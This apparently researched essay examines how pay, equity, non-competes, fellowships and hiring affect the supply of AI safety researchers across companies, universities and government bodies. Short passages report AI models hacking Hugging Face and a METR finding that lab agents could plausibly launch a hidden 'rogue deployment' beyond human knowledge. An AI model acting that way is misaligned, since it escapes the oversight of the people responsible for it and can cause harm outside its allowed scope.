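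Pay in shares also gives safety researchers a financial interest in their company's speed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to a summary by EconoTimes. If a delay lowered the share price by 5% from $83, a researcher with 50,000 shares would lose $207,500, more than a year's pay at the top of the federal scale. The same researcher would gain from a delay that prevented a costly accident. Researchers with shares therefore benefit financially from safety work that protects the company's value, but not from work that protects only the public.

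Anthropic's employees also receive votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October describes Class E shares for all employees except the co-founders. These shares carry votes on "certain limited matters" but no economic rights, so they add nothing to employees' pay. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic planned to use them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. They are presumably also how employees could help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

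Employees who own ordinary Class A shares can vote those too, but have little power on their own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that all Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9%. Other shareholders could decide the result only if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share then follows the split among Class A votes.

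Safety staff would be a minority even among Class E voters, casting between 4% and 19% of the votes if every employee had an equal vote. A vote on who controls the company is also a poor way to stop the release of a particular model.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The highest reported offers to individual researchers came in 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence group. In June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, accused Altman of dishonesty. He told Meta's employees that only a few senior posts attracted such sums, and that these were not simple signing bonuses.

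That summer the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesperson called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Kahn and Goldman (2026) write in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Tulloch joined Meta late in the year. They also mention reports of packages worth hundreds of millions and even billions of dollars.

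If the reported figure was right and the package covered six years, Meta offered Tulloch $250 million a year. That would pay about 560 safety researchers at the top of OpenAI's salary range for the biological and chemical post, almost as many people as McAleese counted in technical safety research worldwide.

The value of an offer can differ greatly from what the recruit eventually receives. In September 2026, a researcher whose Meta package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after one year, according to Kabir. If the package was $1 billion in shares that vested evenly over four years, the researcher would have forfeited $750 million. Reported totals may also depend on bonuses or a rising share price, which is one reason Meta and the journalists could disagree about the same offer.

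The known offers are too few to show what happened to ordinary pay, for safety staff or anyone else.

### Counter-offers, faster vesting and non-competes

Companies also spend heavily to keep employees from leaving. According to Reuters reporting cited by Nolan, OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and in some cases additional shares worth $20 million or more, to employees considering a move to Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever founded SSI after leaving OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman report that he had said SSI might release no product until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. With at least some of its counter-offers, OpenAI was therefore bidding against a company that presented itself as putting safety first. These offers may have reduced the number of people working on safety, unless the employees who stayed were doing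 safety work at OpenAI.

Colleagues who never threatened to leave can also learn from a counter-offer that the quickest way to a raise is to get an outside offer. A safety researcher whose work is hard to judge may have more trouble getting an outside offer than a colleague with a record of successful training runs.

Google and Meta have used faster vesting to attract people. Kahn and Goldman describe large share packages that researchers could turn into cash, sometimes within months. Young companies struggle to match this because their shares are riskier and they can't afford many high cash salaries. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that staff at Thinking Machines were receiving "insane packages" to return to OpenAI.

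Faster vesting makes a job more attractive but gives employees less reason to stay. If all 100,000 units in the earlier example had vested within two years, the researcher could have left with $6 million and forfeited nothing. The company would have had to make a new grant to give the researcher another reason to stay. Faster vesting also benefits safety researchers because they lose less money if they object to a decision and then resign.

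Contracts can also slow departures. A researcher with a long notice period may have to spend it at home on full pay, an arrangement known as garden leave. A non-compete clause bars a researcher from working for rivals for a time after the job ends. According to Nolan, London-based Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months and paying their normal salaries while they had no work to do.

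English courts enforce a noncompete clause only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information. Continuing to pay the researcher probably makes the restriction easier to defend. The delay is useful to Google DeepMind because much of what the researcher knew about unreleased models will be out of date after a year. But if ten safety researchers each wait nine months, the field loses seven and a half years of research.

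California law, which covers the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, makes non-compete clauses void, with narrow exceptions such as for people who sell a business. A researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately, although trade-secret law still forbids them to take confidential information. Companies in California therefore rely more on money to keep people, which may partly explain why their offers have become so large.

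Non-compete clauses and unvested shares affect outside safety organisations differently. A British non-compete clause that bars only moves to rival companies may leave a researcher free to join a university or a government institute at once. A researcher who leaves before shares vest forfeits the same amount whether the next employer is a rival or a nonprofit, but a rival can make up the loss with shares of its own.

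## Moves between rival companies

In the payroll model, recruits may accept less pay from a company they consider careful, which would offset part of the cost of its safety work. Anthropic's compensation costs were running at about $6.8 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so paying 1% less would save it $68 million a year, enough to employ another 53 people at its average cost per employee.

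Lazzaro argued for an effect of this kind in May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI for almost the same job at Anthropic. The move suggested to Lazzaro that a company's safety record was starting to matter in recruitment. Lazzaro also thought that engineers who build models might avoid reckless companies for fear of sharing the blame if something went wrong. Most of the savings would have to come from these engineers, because they far outnumber safety researchers.

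### SignalFire's 2025 figures

The most quoted data on these moves come from the venture capital firm SignalFire's yearly report on technology hiring (2025). SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

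SignalFire took the retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, sometimes with missing or wrong dates. It invests in companies that use AI and uses the same data to help them recruit, so it has an interest in making the data look useful. The figures also cover engineers in general. Safety researchers are a small part of that group, so they could have moved in a different pattern without changing the totals much.

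It isn't clear what the 8 to 1 ratio measures. SignalFire's wording implies that it compared probabilities, but its note on methods doesn't mention adjusting for company size. The ratio may instead count people, with eight moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. OpenAI had about 4.4 times as many employees as Anthropic in early 2023 and 2.6 times as many towards the end of that year, so the average OpenAI employee would then have been only about two to three times as likely to move to Anthropic as the average Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI. That would still be a clear preference for Anthropic, but a much weaker one than 8 to 1 suggests.

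The retention figures are based on small numbers of people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80% retention rate covers people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the group can't have been much larger than 100. In a group of 100, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind would be two people, and its lead over OpenAI would be 13, which is harder to attribute to chance.

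A few months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping engineers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was still hard to assess because the companies were so small and young.

These figures don't include people's reasons for moving. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its culture, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and Claude's popularity among programmers, and did not mention safety. In an article about the same data, Nolan added that Anthropic's commitment to safety "appears" to have attracted some leading engineers, and gave Leike as an example. Both explanations are guesses, and one person could have moved for several of these reasons.

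### Newer figures

SignalFire (2026) published no new figures on moves between the frontier companies, but it found that their staffing had come to resemble that of older technology companies. Human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff at six AI companies, while Olson estimated that safety staff made up 3.4% at four of them.

The best data for 2026 come from the British firm Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. Zeki did not count safety researchers separately. It also left out managers and executives, so it would miss some of the best-known departures from safety teams.

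| Company | Hires for each person who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic's ratio of 22 partly reflects its growth, since a company that more than doubles every year will have a high ratio even if plenty of people leave. Dividing the growth rate by the ratio minus one gives the number of people who leave each year as a share of staff at the start of the year. This comes to about 7% at Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7), so Anthropic still lost staff at about a third of OpenAI's rate. The calculation is rough because it combines a ratio for 2025 with growth over a longer period.

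The destinations of people who left Google DeepMind are harder to explain by a preference for safety. Over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. McAleese estimated in 2025 that Meta had five full-time technical safety researchers, and in 2024 Meta's chief scientist thought the danger AI posed to humanity was overhyped. If a reputation for safety decided most moves, Meta should not have attracted almost as many of these people as Anthropic, or more than OpenAI.

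Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of cash-heavy offers, frustration at Google's position in the race, low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. Others missed the open-ended science Google DeepMind did before it concentrated on its Gemini models. Zeki's researchers suspected that stricter publishing rules had also made the company less attractive, which would fit Stern's finding that biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish. Safety was not among the reasons given.

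OpenAI's record since 2024 is also evidence against a large effect. In 2025, after Leike had left, it hired almost six researchers and engineers for each one it lost, though it should have had trouble hiring if recruits avoid companies that publicly lose safety staff. OpenAI may have had to pay recruits more, but pay rose across the industry that year, so it would be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to a damaged reputation.

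A better test would compare all the safety researchers who left OpenAI for another frontier company with the capabilities researchers who did the same. If 60% of the safety researchers but only 30% of the capabilities researchers chose Anthropic, its reputation would be a plausible reason for the difference. If both groups chose Anthropic equally often, its growth and shares would probably be enough to explain the moves. Apparently nobody has published this comparison, although Zeki or SignalFire could attempt it using job titles and publications.

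### Safety leaders who changed companies

Named cases give some information about motives. Leike, who had complained publicly that OpenAI put products before safety, wrote that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, how a weak model can help train a stronger one, and how to automate alignment research. All three had been part of his work at OpenAI, so Anthropic gained much of the research programme he had led there.

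OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was due to take over Leike's post at the company, according to The Decoder, but he left for Anthropic in August 2024. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, quotes his announcement, in which he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He denied leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research and said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

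Departing co-founders have reasons to be polite, and Leike had described the same leaders very differently three months earlier. But Schulman's account is as direct as Leike's, and treating both moves as judgments against OpenAI's safety record means disregarding what Schulman said. Anthropic's reputation may have attracted him, but he left after only five months for the start-up that became Thinking Machines Lab.

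Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone had founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and led its work on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental illness. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, presented the move as part of Anthropic's continuing success in hiring alignment researchers away from OpenAI.

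Neither account gives Vallone's reason for moving. At Anthropic, Vallone would report to Leike, whose presence may have mattered as much as the company's reputation. Researchers often follow colleagues they trust, so one person's move for the sake of safety can lead several others to move for personal reasons. To outsiders, all of these moves would look like responses to the company's reputation.

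The same week, OpenAI hired three senior people from Thinking Machines. Kahn and Goldman describe them as members of the start-up's founding team, and some had left OpenAI not long before. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems at OpenAI, reportedly returned in the summer to work on recursive self-improvement, a job much closer to capabilities research.

At least one safety specialist, Dylan Scandinaro, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, where he became head of preparedness. OpenAI's Preparedness program had lacked a dedicated head since the spring of 2025. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that when OpenAI advertised the post in December, Altman warned that it would be "stressful". In The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman calls Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and promises to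 work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI.

Scandinaro evidently took the danger seriously and still chose the company with the weaker reputation for safety. The salary and shares may have helped. But a researcher who wants to reduce risk may also think there is more to fix at such a company, and a head of Preparedness has more influence than another member of a large team. A poor reputation can therefore attract some safety specialists, as long as they believe the company will let them change it.

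Three moves to Anthropic and one to OpenAI are too few to generalize about safety researchers, especially since journalists mostly report on people who are already well known. Famous capabilities researchers have also moved to both companies. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI in June 2026 and, within a day, lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, to Anthropic.

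### What OpenAI did after its losses

A company that loses safety staff may improve its practices to win them back or to stop others from leaving. It may also become less careful, because the people most likely to resign are those who would have objected to a risky decision. Suppose ten of a company's 30 safety researchers would openly oppose a rushed release. Eight of those ten leave, and the company hires eight replacements, two of whom would openly oppose such a release. The company still has 30 safety researchers, but the number willing to object has fallen from ten to four.

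OpenAI's record gives some support to both possibilities. It set up the board's safety committee in the same month it closed Superalignment, and later closed AGI Readiness too. Hiring Scandinaro is the clearest case of OpenAI paying to rebuild something it had lost, although this took one person away from another company's safety work.

More leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year. The list does not include their next employers, so it doesn't show whether rivals gained from their departures.

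OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The reorganisation came before Heidecke's departure, so it can't have been a response to losing him, and it may have been one of his reasons for leaving.

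Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave staff a different reason for the change. In a memo that WIRED saw, he wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. A closer connection between safety and research might help staff keep up with that pace, which Chen did not propose to slow.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer, but only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Axios cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the hacking became known. The teams might have missed the danger even if their former leaders had stayed.

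After losing safety researchers, OpenAI seems to have replaced people and changed reporting lines more readily than it gave safety staff more power. Those who left might not have achieved more by staying, since Leike spent months asking for compute while at the company and did not get it.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

The industry's most successful use of staff leverage so far was the campaign by OpenAI employees to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the company's nonprofit board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.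 Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

People still dispute how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Lazzaro reports that Helen Toner, one of those three directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" and had not told it about the release of ChatGPT. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

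The employees were therefore not choosing between a safe company and an unsafe one. Many were loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse. They also stood to make money from a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They overruled the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Because of the crisis, the Superalignment team also lost Sutskever, its strongest advocate.

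OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft in November 2023 was credible because almost all of them joined it and Microsoft had the money and chips to employ them. A safety team has far less leverage. The roughly 25 people OpenAI reassigned from Superalignment would have been about 3% of its workforce in November 2023. If they had all resigned, OpenAI could have kept training and selling models the next day. Capabilities researchers could use their leverage to demand caution, but they would have to want caution, and many hold shares that may lose value if the company slows down.

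### Recruits who come for the money

According to TechRepublic, Anthropic achieved its high retention even though Amodei refused to match the enormous salaries Meta was offering. This is some of the best evidence that people accept less pay to work at Anthropic, but they may have given up less than it seemed, because the company's shares later gained so much value. An employee who turned down Meta in 2025 may have believed in the mission, expected the shares to rise, or both.

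A good reputation can also raise expectations that the company then fails to meet. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI's account of a Wall Street Journal interview. He thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. On 9 September, he announced that he had resigned over the risk of human extinction, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*.

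Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". The sums involved make this plausible. If falling behind lowered Anthropic's share price by 5% from the listing price, the shares behind its employees' options and stock units would lose about $11.6 billion. If its reputation let Anthropic pay employees 1% less, the savings of $68 million a year would take about 170 years to offset that loss. Reputation would have to be worth far more than this to offset a serious delay, perhaps by attracting a few people whom higher pay could not.

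As a company grows, its reputation also becomes a less reliable guide to why people join. Anthropic grew from about 300 employees in late 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 94% of its staff had joined since late 2023. If, hypothetically, 90% of the first 300 came mainly for the mission, all 300 stayed, and half of the next 5,000 came mainly for the mission, the share for the whole company would have fallen from 90% to 52% without anyone changing their mind.

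Axios reported, citing one unnamed person, that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission, but it did not say how many there were. Anthropic would have difficulty identifying them in interviews, since an applicant who wants the shares has every reason to talk about safety. Paying less than rivals would normally deter such applicants, but it would be unlikely to do so while they expected the shares to make them rich.

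## Hiring from universities, nonprofits and government

Hiring by AI companies increases the total number of safety researchers only if it brings someone new into the field, either as the company's recruit or as the replacement for a person it hired from a university, nonprofit or government institute.

### Training programmes

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS, which operates in Berkeley and London. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered twelve weeks of research with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing power, and free housing and meals. Its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and at nonprofits such as METR, which tests frontier models.

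About 2,200 people applied for that summer, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's selection and results. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made around 120 offers, or one for every 18 of the original applicants.

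MATS depends on donors, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Its mentors volunteer their time. When a company hires a MATS graduate, donors have therefore paid for that person's training, and one of the company's own employees may have supervised them for three months.

Anthropic funds its own fellowship, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The fellowship now lasts four months. Each fellow chooses a project proposed by Anthropic's researchers and develops it with a mentor. Applicants do not need a doctorate or experience in machine learning.

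Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, and Anthropic also gets the fellows' research. If 35% of fellows later join Anthropic, the company spends about $360,000 on stipends and computing power for each recruit, a little over three months' compensation for its average employee.

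The fellows mostly use open-source models and the same public interfaces as paying customers. Their work is a partial counterexample to Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need to work inside a company that builds frontier models, although the fellows have mentors who do.

Not all of Anthropic's fellows will be training for safety work. Besides AI safety and security, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, both at least as useful for capabilities research as for safety research.

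OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 that offers funding and mentoring to independent researchers, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes*. The fellowship is too new to have much of a record.

### Where the alumni go

| Programme | People counted | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, extension phase in spring 2024 | 36 fellows | 61% were in full-time safety work within five months |
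| MATS, alumni survey in 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | 78% were in alignment work, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS, announcement for summer 2026 | Alumni of a programme with 446 past fellows | About 80% worked in AI safety or security; around 10% had co-founded start-ups |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | More than 200 fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |

The 1.4% in capabilities work was one person. MATS later listed two more who had answered too late to be counted, and including them raises the share to about 4%. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom combined it with alignment work. More than half of the alumni did not respond, and those who had left safety may have been less likely to respond.

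The share of MATS alumni who joined frontier companies is unknown. A 2025 survey with 123 respondents included the question, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 94% of one 18-person cohort worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, so either the two categories overlap or the answers were coded wrongly.

Anthropic's figure is clearer. If it applies to all 200 fellows, at least 70 people have joined the company through the fellowship. By comparison, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety researchers in September 2025. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" to work on safety elsewhere, but gives no number.

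None of these figures shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs, a London programme, said that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it made this claim only in recruitment posts.

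Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, says a job placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Programmes have asked alumni about the first condition. In MATS's survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is weak evidence. MATS also reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests the opposite, since people that keen might well have entered the field on their own. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on the second condition, which would require asking employers.

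Programmes could easily test the first condition, because they already score their applicants. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, 18 months after the decision. Suppose 24 of the 30 people who narrowly got in are working on safety by then, compared with 18 of the 30 who narrowly missed. Admission would account for only six of the 24, although the programme could advertise that 80% of these fellows had gone into safety.

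Single cohorts are too small for this comparison, so several programmes would have to pool their data. One reader objected that the comparison leaves out the top few fellows, who may account for most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a safety job without help.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner. This is a smaller benefit than creating new researchers, but if MATS brought 120 fellows into safety jobs six months early, the field would still gain 60 person-years of work.

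### Many fellows, few mentors

Kidd also wrote that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS heard of a similar shortage when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Some organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise new hires, so they wanted recruits who needed little supervision. This left fewer places where junior researchers could become senior ones.

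Interviewees expected AI to make this worse. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that an experienced engineer would catch. The interviewees thought demand for junior technical staff would fall within two to five years. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions. It also raises money to train people, so it has an interest in the subject.

Job advertisements are consistent with the interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open posts at eight safety organisations in June. Only 6%, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field the year before. The imbalance between fellows and entry-level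 posts is large, although most fellows were never going to work at those eight organisations and employers fill many jobs without advertising.

A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher to a company therefore can't simply replace them with a recent fellow. Suppose it has two senior researchers who each supervise four juniors. If one leaves and the other can supervise only five people, three juniors have no supervisor, and the nonprofit may lose their useful work as well as the senior researcher's.

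Some of that supervision continues after researchers join a company. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, names Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy, now at Google DeepMind, among MATS's mentors. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes a former fellow who joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts. If an Anthropic employee with average compensation spends one day a week mentoring for twelve weeks, the company contributes about $59,000 of working time.

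Company mentors also influence what newcomers study. Anthropic's fellows, for example, work on questions that match Anthropic's research priorities. Those may be excellent questions, but a newcomer who wants to investigate how a company handles its own safety incidents would probably do better with a mentor outside that company.

### What universities lose

The best data on departures from universities cover AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published academic papers with confidential US Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a neighbouring subject than in any other field. Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

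Moves out of universities sped up after 2017. Young researchers accounted for most of the increase, and they went mainly to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic were both much younger, so the pattern reflects hiring by companies such as Google and Microsoft.

After leaving for good, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, though they had obtained few before. A safety professor who published three papers a year would publish about one after the same decline. The professor might do just as much safety work, but outsiders could see and check less of it.

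Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closer to showing how companies find these people. Using data on 150,000 computer scientists, they compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Thomas-Walters wants this kind of comparison from the fellowships. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years.

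Companies use public research to identify recruits, who publish less research after they are hired. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this results in about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave universities for companies, and that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential. Working at a company may be the cause, but if companies hire people just after their best paper, their next few papers will usually look worse wherever they work.

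The papers that companies do publish are widely cited. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared company and university research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies published 1,527 papers with an average of 78 citations each, and universities published 3,578 with an average of 22. Companies therefore had more citations in total, and their lead was even greater in research on safety and reliability. Papers about famous models attract citations partly because the models are famous, so the difference overstates how much better the companies' research is. Researchers outside the companies can still use the published methods. Anthropic's fellows, for instance, released a tool that partly traces the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

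Universities also lose teachers when professors leave, because those professors stop taking doctoral students who would have been among the next decade's mentors. Some academics keep their university posts and work for companies as well. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics were getting a growing share of their income from second jobs, though the records they used leave out most consulting.

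### Losses at funders and public bodies

Evidence on nonprofits and governments consists mostly of individual cases. Carlsmith, for example, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and led its team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. The team also aimed to help sceptical outsiders examine the reasoning behind this large donor's views on AI, and its work did help them. Carlsmith's job at Anthropic, working on Claude's character, does not serve that purpose, but a count of safety staff would include both jobs equally.

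Companies also hire public officials for jobs outside research. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk science. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs and intended to keep the ARIA post. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had approved the arrangement with safeguards, but that he gave up the chair five days after joining the company, after senior MPs objected to the conflict of interest. Britain lost an experienced official, though not a safety researcher, to a company it has to deal with.

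UK AISI, the largest public employer in this market for which good information exists, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's pay ceiling makes recruiting difficult, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some staff called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The institute would then depend on a steady supply of replacements.

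UK AISI can recruit abroad for most technical jobs, but it warns that some posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. When a cleared specialist leaves, the institute may have to choose a replacement from a much smaller group.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. That would pay for fewer than eight people at Anthropic's average compensation cost per employee.

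AISI, CAISI and METR have apparently not published how many researchers leave each year or where they go. Nor have Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Kidd considers a full-time offer from AISI, METR, Apollo or Redwood more prestigious than a place at MATS, so these four can probably attract good junior staff, but that is little evidence of whether they can keep senior staff.

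### Researchers who leave the companies

Several influential people have also moved the other way, from AI companies to government. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer. She became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, partly to recruit more people like them.

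Others founded their own organisations. Among former OpenAI employees, Beth Barnes founded METR, Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, and Steven Adler co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards. These people are hard for a company to mislead because they know how the companies train and test their models. A head of research can also attract and train a dozen others, so gaining one senior researcher from a company may make up for losing several junior researchers to the companies.

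Training programmes also add to the outside organisations. If 10% of MATS's 446 past fellows have co-founded something, that is about 45 people. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

Former company staff may bring a financial interest with them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. This avoided a conflict of interest but meant forgoing a large gain, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 The New York Times reported a possible value of $900 billion. A researcher who leaves Anthropic today with vested shares may be unable to sell them until the lock-up allows it.

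### Independent evaluators and the demand for auditors

Outside evaluators compete with AI companies for skilled staff and depend on them for access to models. Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. Readers have more reason to trust such a finding, whether it is alarming or reassuring, when the evaluators don't work for the companies they evaluate.

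The companies can withdraw access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI might not get to test the two companies' latest models before release. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. AISI could also lose staff if it loses access, because many of its researchers presumably took lower pay for the chance to study the newest models.

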